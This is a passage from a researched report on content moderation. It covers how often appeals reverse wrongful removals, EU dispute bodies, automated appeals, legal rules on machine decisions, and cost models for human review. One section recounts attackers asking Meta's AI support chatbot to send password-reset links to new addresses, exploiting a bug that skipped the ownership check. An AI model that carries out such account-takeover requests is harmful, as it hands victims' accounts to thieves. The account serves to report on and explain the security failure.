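| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 50% | 10% |

The reversal rate is much higher than the error rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It also does not measure how much damage appeals repair, since appeals correct five times as many mistakes in the first column as in the second.

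TikTok's figures show a similar contrast. Its 46% reversal rate amounts to about 7.1 million decisions, less than 3% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative in those six months. Some of the complaints may concern other decisions, so the comparison is approximate.

### Who gives up?

No public figures show how many wrongly affected users never appeal. The available evidence covers people who have already appealed once or who belong to a particular group. YouTube uploaders, for example, abandon about 94% of the copyright disputes they lose. In the second half of 2025, users took 14,989 disputes about the largest platforms to outside bodies, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. That is about one for every 1,800 complaints the platforms had rejected. Some of the other users probably accepted the decision, while others may not have known they could go further.

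The DSA also lets platforms suspend users from complaining if they repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in that half-year, or roughly one for every five complaints it decided. Some of those users may have been filing baseless complaints in bulk. But YouTube judges the complaints itself, so a user whose valid complaints it keeps rejecting could lose the chance to make more.

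Organisations can persist with appeals more easily than an individual with one missing post, who has less reason to learn the procedure. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which one outside body was able to review the content. All three wanted platforms to remove hate speech, not restore posts.

Some users censor themselves, as did most of the 14 artists Dergacheva and Katzenbach interviewed about copyright filters. Appeals can't repair that loss, because there is no removal to appeal when a user never publishes the post.

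### Review outside the platform

Since the DSA took effect, EU users have been able to take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven were operating by September 2026. All were free to users, and the platform paid whether it won or lost. Their decisions are not binding, though platforms must engage with them in good faith.

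The European Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok brought to outside bodies in the first half of 2025. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. In the second half of the year, they decided 7,770 disputes about all the largest platforms, and the platforms lost 85.5% of them. Outside bodies often rule for the user when a platform sends no evidence, so the increase doesn't show that moderation became worse.

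Sullivan and colleagues, drawing on their experience with a working group of platforms, blame the fee structure for encouraging quantity over quality. They point to a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, before the DSA existed. In a game that imitated content moderation, the platform made more accurate decisions when outside review was available. But the complainant had to pay a significant fee, which the platform refunded only if the complaint succeeded, and the ruling was binding.

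The EU system has neither feature. The law allows a small fee, but bodies that compete for users have little reason to charge one, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. A fee would discourage weak complaints and spare platforms the cost of answering them. It would also deter some people with good cases, who may already appeal too rarely. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger in Europe, where platforms can ignore the bodies' rulings.

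### Rulings without evidence

Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, relies on platforms' cooperation to review removed posts and suspensions. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025), but is a separate organisation. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the post, or for the last post that led to a suspension. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour, without judging whether the platform was right. If a post is still online, the centre can view it through the user's link instead.

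Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes and could consider about 12,400 of them. The table shows the decisions reported in its *Transparency Report May 2026*.

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

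Users won 88% of all these decisions but only 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. The 59% combines different kinds of dispute. The Centre disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so neither figure is the platform's overall error rate.

Suspended users fared much worse. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes to the Centre, about two-thirds of all eligible disputes from individuals, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*. The Centre received the material it needed for a review in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned about 35% of those suspensions, so only around 50 people, or 1% of the 5,000, won a ruling based on evidence. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts.

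The 35% may not apply to the other suspensions. Platforms might find it easier to supply evidence when the violation is clear, in which case the remaining suspensions would include a larger share of mistakes. They might also have kept better records for some types of violation than for others.

Platforms give several reasons for not sending evidence. Some told the Centre they couldn't locate the content, and some sent only the user's profile description. The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said platforms often cite "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*. In 2025, YouTube said it couldn't share users' data without an agreement that protected their privacy (Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025)).

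That concern was reasonable, but the agreement didn't solve the problem. YouTube and Appeals Centre Europe later signed one, and the first content arrived. But the Centre received two of the more than 850 items it requested from Google between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

In those 12 months, the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions for which it could review the content, up from 59%. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reported that the Centre had begun to handle many more disputes about scams that platforms had left up, and that it found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 such cases. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that platforms were removing more innocent posts.

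An outside body also can't repair the damage in cases it excludes. In the year to March 2026, the Centre didn't accept disputes about copyright, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't help many people who had faced the most serious false accusation. Its scope seems to have widened since then, because child exploitation and abuse accounted for 29% of eligible Irish disputes in its latest report.

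### Winning without getting the account back

Outside rulings aren't binding, so a user can win and still get nothing. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks what happens after its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 users got what they wanted in 69% of its cases against TikTok, 53% of those against LinkedIn and under 7% of those against Meta's platforms. These rates include requests to remove other people's posts.

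User Rights judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. But in 66% of its decisions on restricted content, where it expected to receive the post, it ruled on the basis of missing information instead of a full review. A platform may see little reason to restore a post when User Rights ruled without examining it. After a full legal review, User Rights still disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases, so missing evidence doesn't explain all its rulings against platforms. Eder and Russo, who report these figures, work for User Rights, which benefits if people see outside review as valuable, though the figures also show how often outside review fails.

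At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can change its decision immediately, before any ruling. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, but the rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another. This is often the best outcome for users, because they don't have to wait for a ruling that the platform might ignore.

The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission, concluded in November 2026 that the system works but depends on better cooperation. It found problems with the exchange of evidence, the implementation of decisions and how platforms tell users that outside review exists. TikTok, for example, told a group of dispute bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve this information by the end of the year. When Appeals Centre Europe followed up in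 December, it got no reply.

### Appeals judged by machines

Software may decide the appeal as well as the original case. For example, it removed the Al-Shifa hospital video and rejected the appeal, both without human review. It is less clear who decides appeals against Meta's bans. In March 2026, Meta said that people would still make the final decision on disabled accounts. The Next Web reports that the company also planned to give AI more power over appeals and later laid off people who had been doing this work. More than 60,000 users have petitioned Meta to explain its bans and let people review appeals.

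Users can't reliably tell whether a person or software judged their appeal. Meta took a week to reject Camille Hanson's appeal over her English-teaching business and told her that she couldn't request another review. It closed Jasmine Ault's case within minutes, according to SmarterArticles. A fast answer suggests that software made the decision, but a slow one is weaker evidence that a person did, because an appeal can wait a week in a queue before a model processes it.

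A second decision is useful only if it can differ from the first. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts. If the same model scores them again with the same information and threshold, it will probably reject nearly all the appeals. A reviewer who errs in 10% of cases, independently of the model, would restore about 900 posts. A different model could restore any number between these, depending on how many of the first model's weaknesses it shares.

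The information a reviewer has may matter as much as whether the reviewer is a person or software. A model given the user's explanation could correct a mistake that a person who saw only the picture would repeat. Google's reviewers, for instance, examined a father's medical photographs of his son without seeing the nurse's request for them. An automated review also restored the No Kings account about an hour after Meta suspended it, faster than most human appeals. The EU complaint totals combine appeals judged by people with those judged by software, so they can't show which kind corrects more mistakes.

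### Reporters and paid support

Some people regain their accounts only after a journalist contacts the platform. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, had spent nine years building her Instagram account when she posted a video of herself and her daughter. Meta closed the account and rejected the appeal she filed minutes later. It restored the account and apologised after ABC News called, SmarterArticles reports.

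Each of these cases involves two mistakes, a wrongful ban and a wrongly rejected appeal. Meta presumably had the same video when it refused Archer's appeal as when it apologised, so it could have corrected the ban without a reporter's help. Such reversals show that some failed appeals could have succeeded with a more careful review, but few users can get one by going to the press.

Paying for support doesn't guarantee help from a person either. Ault bought Meta's verification subscription for $14.99 because she expected it to include such help, but she reached another chatbot, which closed her request because she had "reached her limit of support interactions". Other subscribers told TechCrunch in 2025 that support agents were dismissive or closed their chats. These complaints don't show how often paid support works. Still, a platform that sells access to better support can profit from people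 trying to undo its mistakes.

### When recovery is too easy

A platform also has to keep thieves from using its recovery process. In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant that it said would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. The following spring, attackers used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts.

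An attacker only had to ask the chatbot to send a password-reset link to a new email address. Meta's system was supposed to check whether the address belonged to the account's owner, but it skipped this check because of a bug in a separate part of the software. The attacker could then set a new password, unless the account used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta explained the fault in a notice to Maine's attorney general, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026).

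Internal Meta documents described in The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000. They included an account from Barack Obama's presidency that had been dormant since 2017. Meta's notice lists at least 20,225 affected people. Both figures could be right if, as Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports, attackers compromised roughly 20,000 of the 34,000 accounts. The dates are less certain, as The Star places the discovery of the bug in May, while Maine's listing dates the first attacks to around 17 April.

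The attack concerned lost passwords, but password recovery and ban appeals can both let a thief in or keep the rightful owner out. A stricter identity check makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

Even so, the attack is weak evidence against making appeals easier. It worked because the system failed to compare two email addresses, not because it misjudged a difficult identity claim. A simple automatic check could have compared them without inconveniencing honest users. Meta removed the faulty path and paused that recovery tool, but continued with its wider plans for AI support.

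### What restoration does not return

A restored post may come back too late to reach its audience. If the number of new views a post attracts halves every day, a post restored after three days will have missed seven-eighths of its potential views, unless the platform promotes it again. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue decisions in the year to March 2026. It has since cut the average by two weeks, but it is still far too slow for a post about a protest or an election. An old family photograph loses much less of its value during the wait.

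Getting an account back doesn't recover the income lost while it was closed either. A shop that earns €200 a day through Instagram would lose €13,000 in 65 days, even if every customer returned afterwards. Ault, who works in marketing, said prospective clients couldn't see her portfolio while her accounts were closed. A client who hires someone else in the meantime may not come back.

Appealing also takes time. Ault stayed up about 26 hours trying to save her account. After hackers took over Athenia Rodney's accounts, she sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn. She got the accounts back only after the *New York Times* intervened. Recovery may not last, either. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright and then restored it once more, according to The Next Web.

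Restoring an account doesn't by itself repair the owner's reputation. Meta apologized to Archer, but an apology to the owner doesn't reach customers who noticed the page had disappeared or heard that the reason was child exploitation.

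## What does the law require when a machine decides?

When Meta banned Athenia Rodney, no federal law in the United States gave her the right to have a person review the decision. In the European Union, she would have had that right, but only after complaining. EU law generally lets software remove a post or close an account by itself, but requires human involvement if the user appeals.

### The first decision and the complaint

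Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers a platform's initial decision. When a platform removes or hides a post, stops payments or suspends an account for a breach of the law or its own rules, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule at issue and the ways to contest the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the content and what part software played in the decision.

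A platform that closes an account on a classifier's score alone can comply with Article 17, as long as it tells the user that the decision was automated and gives proper reasons. An email with no specific reason, like the one Fran Soza Martínez reported receiving in Berlin, would be hard to defend. Platforms don't have to give reasons for acting against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. Explanations would help spammers evade the filters, but a person whom the software mistakes for a spammer may get no explanation either.

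Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform can't decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

Platforms could argue about how closely a person has to look, but the text fits better with a requirement that a person consider every complaint. "Supervise" might describe a manager who checks a sample of a model's decisions, but if a model rejects a complaint that nobody reads, that decision seems solely automated. Even if a person has to consider every complaint, a reviewer who approves hundreds of a model's draft answers an hour would add little.

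Human review takes far fewer people if it covers only complaints instead of every automated decision. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and labelled roughly 154 million decisions as fully automated. If each case takes a minute and a reviewer works 900 hours in six months, reviewing the complaints would take about 285 full-time reviewers, and reviewing the automated decisions would take about 2,850. The drawback of reviewing only complaints is that nobody looks at a wrongful removal unless the user complains.

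Article 21 provides for the outside dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 makes the largest platforms report every six months and break the indicators down by EU language, though the results are hard to compare. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints, outside bodies and reporting.

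According to the recitals of the *Digital Services Act*, users can also complain to a national regulator or claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Act. But the Act doesn't require regulators to rule on individual posts. A regulator can make a platform fix its complaints process without deciding whether a particular user should get an account back.

### The Commission's case against Meta

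On 24 October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users who appealed couldn't give their reasons or supply evidence, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

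This was a serious defect even if a person decided every appeal, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the user's explanation can repeat the software's mistake, as the case of the father's medical photographs suggests.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, so the changes are due by the end of March 2027. Users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. People will also be able to reach Meta's form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20.

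The Commission settled these complaints by accepting commitments from Meta, without a fine or a final finding that Meta had broken the law. The commitments it has described don't specify who will read the new explanations. Article 20(6) still applies, but Meta could have a language model read them, so the Commission will need to check what Meta's reviewers actually do.

The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive adverts and the visibility of political content. On 3 December the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had done too little against scam adverts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies including better proactive detection and more training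 and resources for human reviewers. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the final decision goes against it. It therefore faces pressure to catch more violations at the same time as it has to make wrongful removals easier to contest. If it lowers its thresholds for removing content in order to catch more, users will have more removals to contest.

### When a restriction is a "significant" decision

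The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to the first decision as well as the appeal. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them.

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A platform would probably rely on the first, arguing that it can't enforce its terms across millions of accounts in any other way. It would still have to let users obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Even where Article 22 applies, then, users may get human review only after a ban. In November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

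A case in Amsterdam tested what "solely automated" and "significant" mean. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, posted on X, formerly Twitter, about an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. The post included a news headline containing the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software associated the post with child exploitation and hid his account from search. Five days later, after a further review, X decided the restriction was unjustified and lifted it. X didn't tell him about either step at the time, and he learned of the restriction because other users couldn't find his account.

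X argued that the decision wasn't automated, because people had set the software's parameters. The district court, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), rejected this on 4 July 2024. It held that a person has to take part in the decision on the individual case. Human involvement begins only when someone with the authority to change the restriction reviews it, considering all the relevant information.

The court found the effect significant because Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. It also cited the possible consequences, such as trouble entering the United States, if X had reported him to the American clearing house for child abuse material. The second reason is weaker because X denied having reported him, and the court found too little evidence that it had.

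The ruling did not stop X from restricting accounts automatically while it investigates. The court faulted X for failing to inform Mekić and ordered it to disclose the factors behind the decision and other records about his account or pay €4,000 a day.

A day later, in a separate case, the same court found that X had also breached the DSA. According to Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, X's first two explanations were too vague, and its help centre didn't give users an adequate way to contact the company. Mekić received the $1.87 he had asked for as symbolic compensation for the days when his paid subscription didn't give him the promised visibility. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, knew of no earlier award of damages under the DSA.

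X appealed the data ruling and lost on 14 April 2026. It had supplied only about 10% of the data it held on Mekić, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), and the daily penalty of €4,000 remained. The Dutch government saw the ruling as applying existing law on data access. Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the ruling makes clear that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. This helps users find out how a machine assessed them, but the right of access is separate from the right in Article 22.

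Few users would spend two and a half years suing a company over a five-day restriction. Complaining to a regulator isn't always an alternative. Members of parliament noted that the Dutch consumer authority had declined to act on Mekić's complaint partly because he was already suing.

Meta reduced the reach of a politician's Facebook page during 2021, deleted some of his posts and put warnings on the page. According to Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, the appeal court in Ghent, Belgium, held in June 2024 that only the reduced reach affected him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, because he needed an audience for his political messages. Meta couldn't rely on the contract exception, because no person had taken part in the decision and the politician had no way to contest it.

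The court nevertheless found the deletions unlawful too, because Meta hadn't properly informed users about its automated decisions. Only one of the four kinds of post the court examined, about a terrorist attack, complied with Facebook's rules. A removal can therefore be correct under a platform's rules and still break the law. An error rate based on those rules would not count such removals as errors.

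Neither court dealt with a permanently closed account. But if five days of reduced visibility are significant for someone who uses an account for work, a permanent ban on a shop or a journalist should be too. The argument is less certain for someone who has lost only family photographs and contacts. The guidelines cited in the Amsterdam case would help that user, because they treat a lasting effect as one sign of significance.

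A platform might not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a classifier's score if reviewers rely heavily on it.

### Copyright filters that must not block lawful uploads

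EU copyright law is stricter about the first decision. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube directly liable for infringing uploads unless they have made best efforts to obtain licences and to keep out works that the owners have identified. They must also take down infringing uploads when an owner notifies them, and try to prevent them from being uploaded again. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts that lead to filtering.

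In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, decided in April 2022, the Court agreed that the directive in effect forces many platforms to filter uploads automatically, and that this limits freedom of expression. It upheld the rules because the directive contains safeguards, including a ban on preventing lawful uploads from appearing. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would not comply. Platforms also can't be required to block material whose legality they would have to assess independently.

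Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*, conclude from the ruling and the Commission's guidance that restoring lawful videos after a complaint isn't enough. They say platforms should automatically block only obvious infringements and let doubtful uploads appear. The DSA, by contrast, has no general rule that software may act only in obvious cases.

YouTube's Content ID doesn't fit these rules neatly. The directive requires human review of decisions to block or remove an upload, but on YouTube the company that made the claim decides the dispute. The ban on over-blocking concerns whether people can see an upload, so it may not help the many uploaders who lose only their advertising income.

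Germany tried to turn the principle into rules that software can apply. Its law, in force since August 2021, presumes that some uploads are lawful if they combine less than half of someone else's work with other material. The table shows how this works for a three-minute song, assuming the uploader has no licence and earns little or nothing from the video.

| Upload | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
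| A review with a 12-second clip | Let it appear, because the clip is no longer than 15 seconds |
| A review with a 40-second clip | Let it appear if the uploader marks the use as lawful |
| The whole song | Block it if the owner has asked for blocking |

The limit for text is 160 characters. The copyright owner can complain about an upload that has appeared, and a trusted owner can have it blocked at once if a person has reviewed it and the owner declares that it seriously harms the work's earnings. A filter can check whether a clip is longer than 15 seconds, but it can't recognise a parody. The drawbacks are that some infringing clips will appear and that some lawful uses will depend on the uploader knowing about the marking option.

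Platforms seem to have done little to adapt to the German law. Brieske and Peukert compared the published terms and help pages of eight services before and after it took effect, using 514 documents from July to November 2021, and found only a few changes, most of them about filtering. Published terms may not match what the software does, and the study ended less than four months after the law took effect, so it is better evidence of what platforms told users than of how many lawful uploads they blocked.

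### Why banned users rarely win in the United States

American law leaves most decisions about removing content and suspending accounts to the platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have generally applied this to removals and bans, because deciding what to carry is part of publishing. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Neither protection requires a person to have made the decision.

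Contract law seldom helps users, because platforms write the contracts. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeal court rejected a banned writer's claims, relying on Section 230 and on terms that let Twitter close accounts for any reason or none. But in Mekić's case, the Amsterdam court held that a similar clause, which let X suspend a paid service at any time without a reason, was unfair to consumers.

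Users can't usually rely on the constitutional right to free speech either, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A federal appeals court applied this rule to YouTube in *Prager University v. Google* (2020) and to Meta in *Children's Health Defense v. Meta* (2024).

Platforms have speech rights of their own. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited what large platforms could remove and required them to explain removals. Texas also required an appeals process. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that choosing and arranging posts for a feed is protected expression. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law.

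Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that the constitutional answer might differ if a company let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful, because it might be unclear whether a person had made an expressive choice. If courts accept that argument, automating moderation could weaken a platform's constitutional defence against state laws, but it would not change the platform's protection under Section 230.

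Users have a better chance of suing successfully if the platform made a specific promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar contract claims based on Meta's alleged promise to act against scam adverts. A banned user might similarly sue over a broken promise of human review, if that promise was part of the contract. Meta's announcement that people would make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts may not meet that condition.

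In 2022, a federal judge dismissed Donald Trump's lawsuit against Twitter over his ban. In 2025, after he had returned to the presidency, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his claims, X about $10 million and YouTube $24.5 million. Settlements set no legal precedent, and other banned users don't have a president's bargaining power.

### Deadlines that favour software

Some laws encourage automation by giving platforms very little time. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. In practice, large platforms need matching software to find the copies.

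India's deadlines are much shorter. Amended rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut the time for complying with a court or government order from 36 hours to three. For complaints about intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that misses these deadlines risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts. Platforms that offer tools for making synthetic content must also use technical measures, which can include automated ones, to prevent unlawful material.

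A shorter deadline requires many more reviewers during a surge, even if the total work stays the same. Suppose 6,000 complaints arrive at once and each takes ten minutes to review, for a total of 1,000 hours. A 48-hour deadline would require about 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, a 24-hour deadline about 42, and a two-hour deadline 500. Most of those 500 would have nothing to do once the surge passed, so a platform has a strong reason to let software decide.

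The pressure is greatest when the platform has to judge a complaint itself, because a private complaint may be mistaken or malicious. A court order identifies what must come down, so complying quickly takes little judgment.

Liability also changes the threshold for removal, *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the platform's loss from a wrongful removal and *b* its loss from a missed violation. Suppose that without the law *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, so the threshold is 0.8. If a penalty for missed violations raised *b* to 4 and legal protection for mistaken removals lowered *a* to 1, the threshold would fall to 0.2. The Take It Down Act both penalises platforms that fail to remove images after valid requests and protects those that remove lawful images in good faith. It gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting.

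There is good reason to remove intimate images quickly, because they can reach a victim's family and colleagues within hours. Later removal cannot make those people forget what they saw, whereas a platform can restore an image it removed by mistake.

Lawmakers can set short deadlines without requiring automation. The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order from a national authority. Authorities can't require platforms to use automated tools, and the regulation calls for human oversight where platforms choose to use them. A platform that receives orders at night may still find it hard to meet the deadline without software.

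In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a law against online hate. The law would have given platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts that users reported, and one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material that the authorities identified. The Council found that the 24-hour rule would encourage platforms to remove reported posts whether or not the posts were illegal, because platforms would have to judge many reports quickly and risked a penalty for each failure to remove.

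## What reduces wrongful removals before anyone has to appeal?

Platforms can have people review the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and can limit the damage from mistakes that software still makes. They can't have a person check every decision, because they make millions of decisions a day and some laws give them only two hours to act.

### When human review is worth its cost

Let *p* again be the probability that a post or account breaks a rule, *a* the cost of wrongful action and *b* the cost of a missed violation. A review costs *h*, which includes the reviewer's pay, any harm from the delay and the strain of looking at disturbing material. If the reviewer is always right, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pb*, acting automatically costs (1 − *p*)*a*, and review costs *h*. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

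*h*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *h*/*a*.

Below this range, a violation is too unlikely to be worth checking for. Above it, the user is too unlikely to be innocent.

The table applies the rule to the suspected abuse image discussed earlier, using the same invented costs and a review cost of 0.5. The platform has to decide whether to hide the image and whether to close the account that posted it.

| | Hide the image | Close the account |
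|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongful action, *a* | 1 | 30 |
| Cost of a missed violation, *b* | 9 | 10 |
| Threshold without any review | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Review pays if the reviewer is always right | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.98 |
| Review pays if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time | 0.07 to 0.22 | 0.29 to 0.95 |

If the image scores 0.8, software should hide it immediately, but a person should decide about the account. Closing the account automatically has a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm, for an expected harm of 6. Leaving it open has an expected harm of 8, and the burden of review is equivalent to 0.5 units.

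The range is wider for the account because a wrongful ban does much more harm. If a ban did 1 unit of harm, software could close accounts by itself at any score above 0.5. At 30 units, the score has to be above 0.98. The greater harm also justifies a more careful review. Review is never worthwhile if *h* exceeds *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.9 for the image and 7.5 for the account.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, whether or not there was a violation, review costs *h* + *e*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*], and it pays when

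(*h* + *ea*) / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*) < *p* < ((1 − *e*)*a* − *h*) / ((1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*).

The last row of the table shows the result for an error rate of 10%. The range shrinks at both ends because a reviewer who sees mostly innocent accounts will wrongly close some of them, and one who sees mostly guilty accounts will leave some of those open.

Adding reviewers can reduce errors. When Meta samples past decisions to estimate its precision, two people may judge the same post, and a third settles disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). If each reviewer errs independently 10% of the time, this method errs 2.8% of the time and needs 2.18 reviews on average. For an account that scores 0.8, the expected loss falls from 1.9 with one reviewer to about 1.5 with this method. The gain is smaller if all three reviewers lack the same information.

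The best evidence for having people review selected cases comes from a study of Twitter, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, with three people judging each tweet. They then tested several classifiers and the language model GPT-5.1. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Many of the false alarms were tweets that used crude or aggressive language without attacking a protected group.

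The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A reviewer reading that 3.2% would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 (0.29%) in a random sample.

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated the cost of such review, assuming a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power. Preventing 80% of users' exposure to hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Doing so in all eight languages studied would have cost 7.9%. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results. The simulation mainly measured exposure to hate, so it is weaker evidence of how many innocent posts reviewers would have saved from removal. The annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, so reviewers would have made mistakes too.

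### Meta's decision to remove less

Requiring filters to be more certain before they remove a post costs less than hiring reviewers. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop using filters to look for every kind of violation and focus them on illegal and other serious ones. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported the post. It would also require much higher confidence before a filter removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

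By August, Meta's reported mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Among other changes, the company had given some classifiers more information to improve their accuracy.

Part of the fall probably came from Meta removing less. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that wrongful removals rise and fall with total removals if precision stays the same. Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. At constant precision, that drop would have cut mistakes in this category by 54%. Actions against bullying fell by 35%, from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

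Precision also seems to have improved, but by less than the 75% figure suggests. The table shows Meta's worldwide numbers, along with the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which is the share of views that went to such posts.

| Period | Precision | Prevalence of violent content, Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 80–90%, excluding large spam attacks | 0.06–0.07% |
| July–September 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
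| April–June 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

If these precision figures are comparable, the share of removals that were wrong fell from 10–20% to 8–9%. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta still counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, together over 570,000 a day. Meta emphasizes that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but most posts were never at risk of removal.

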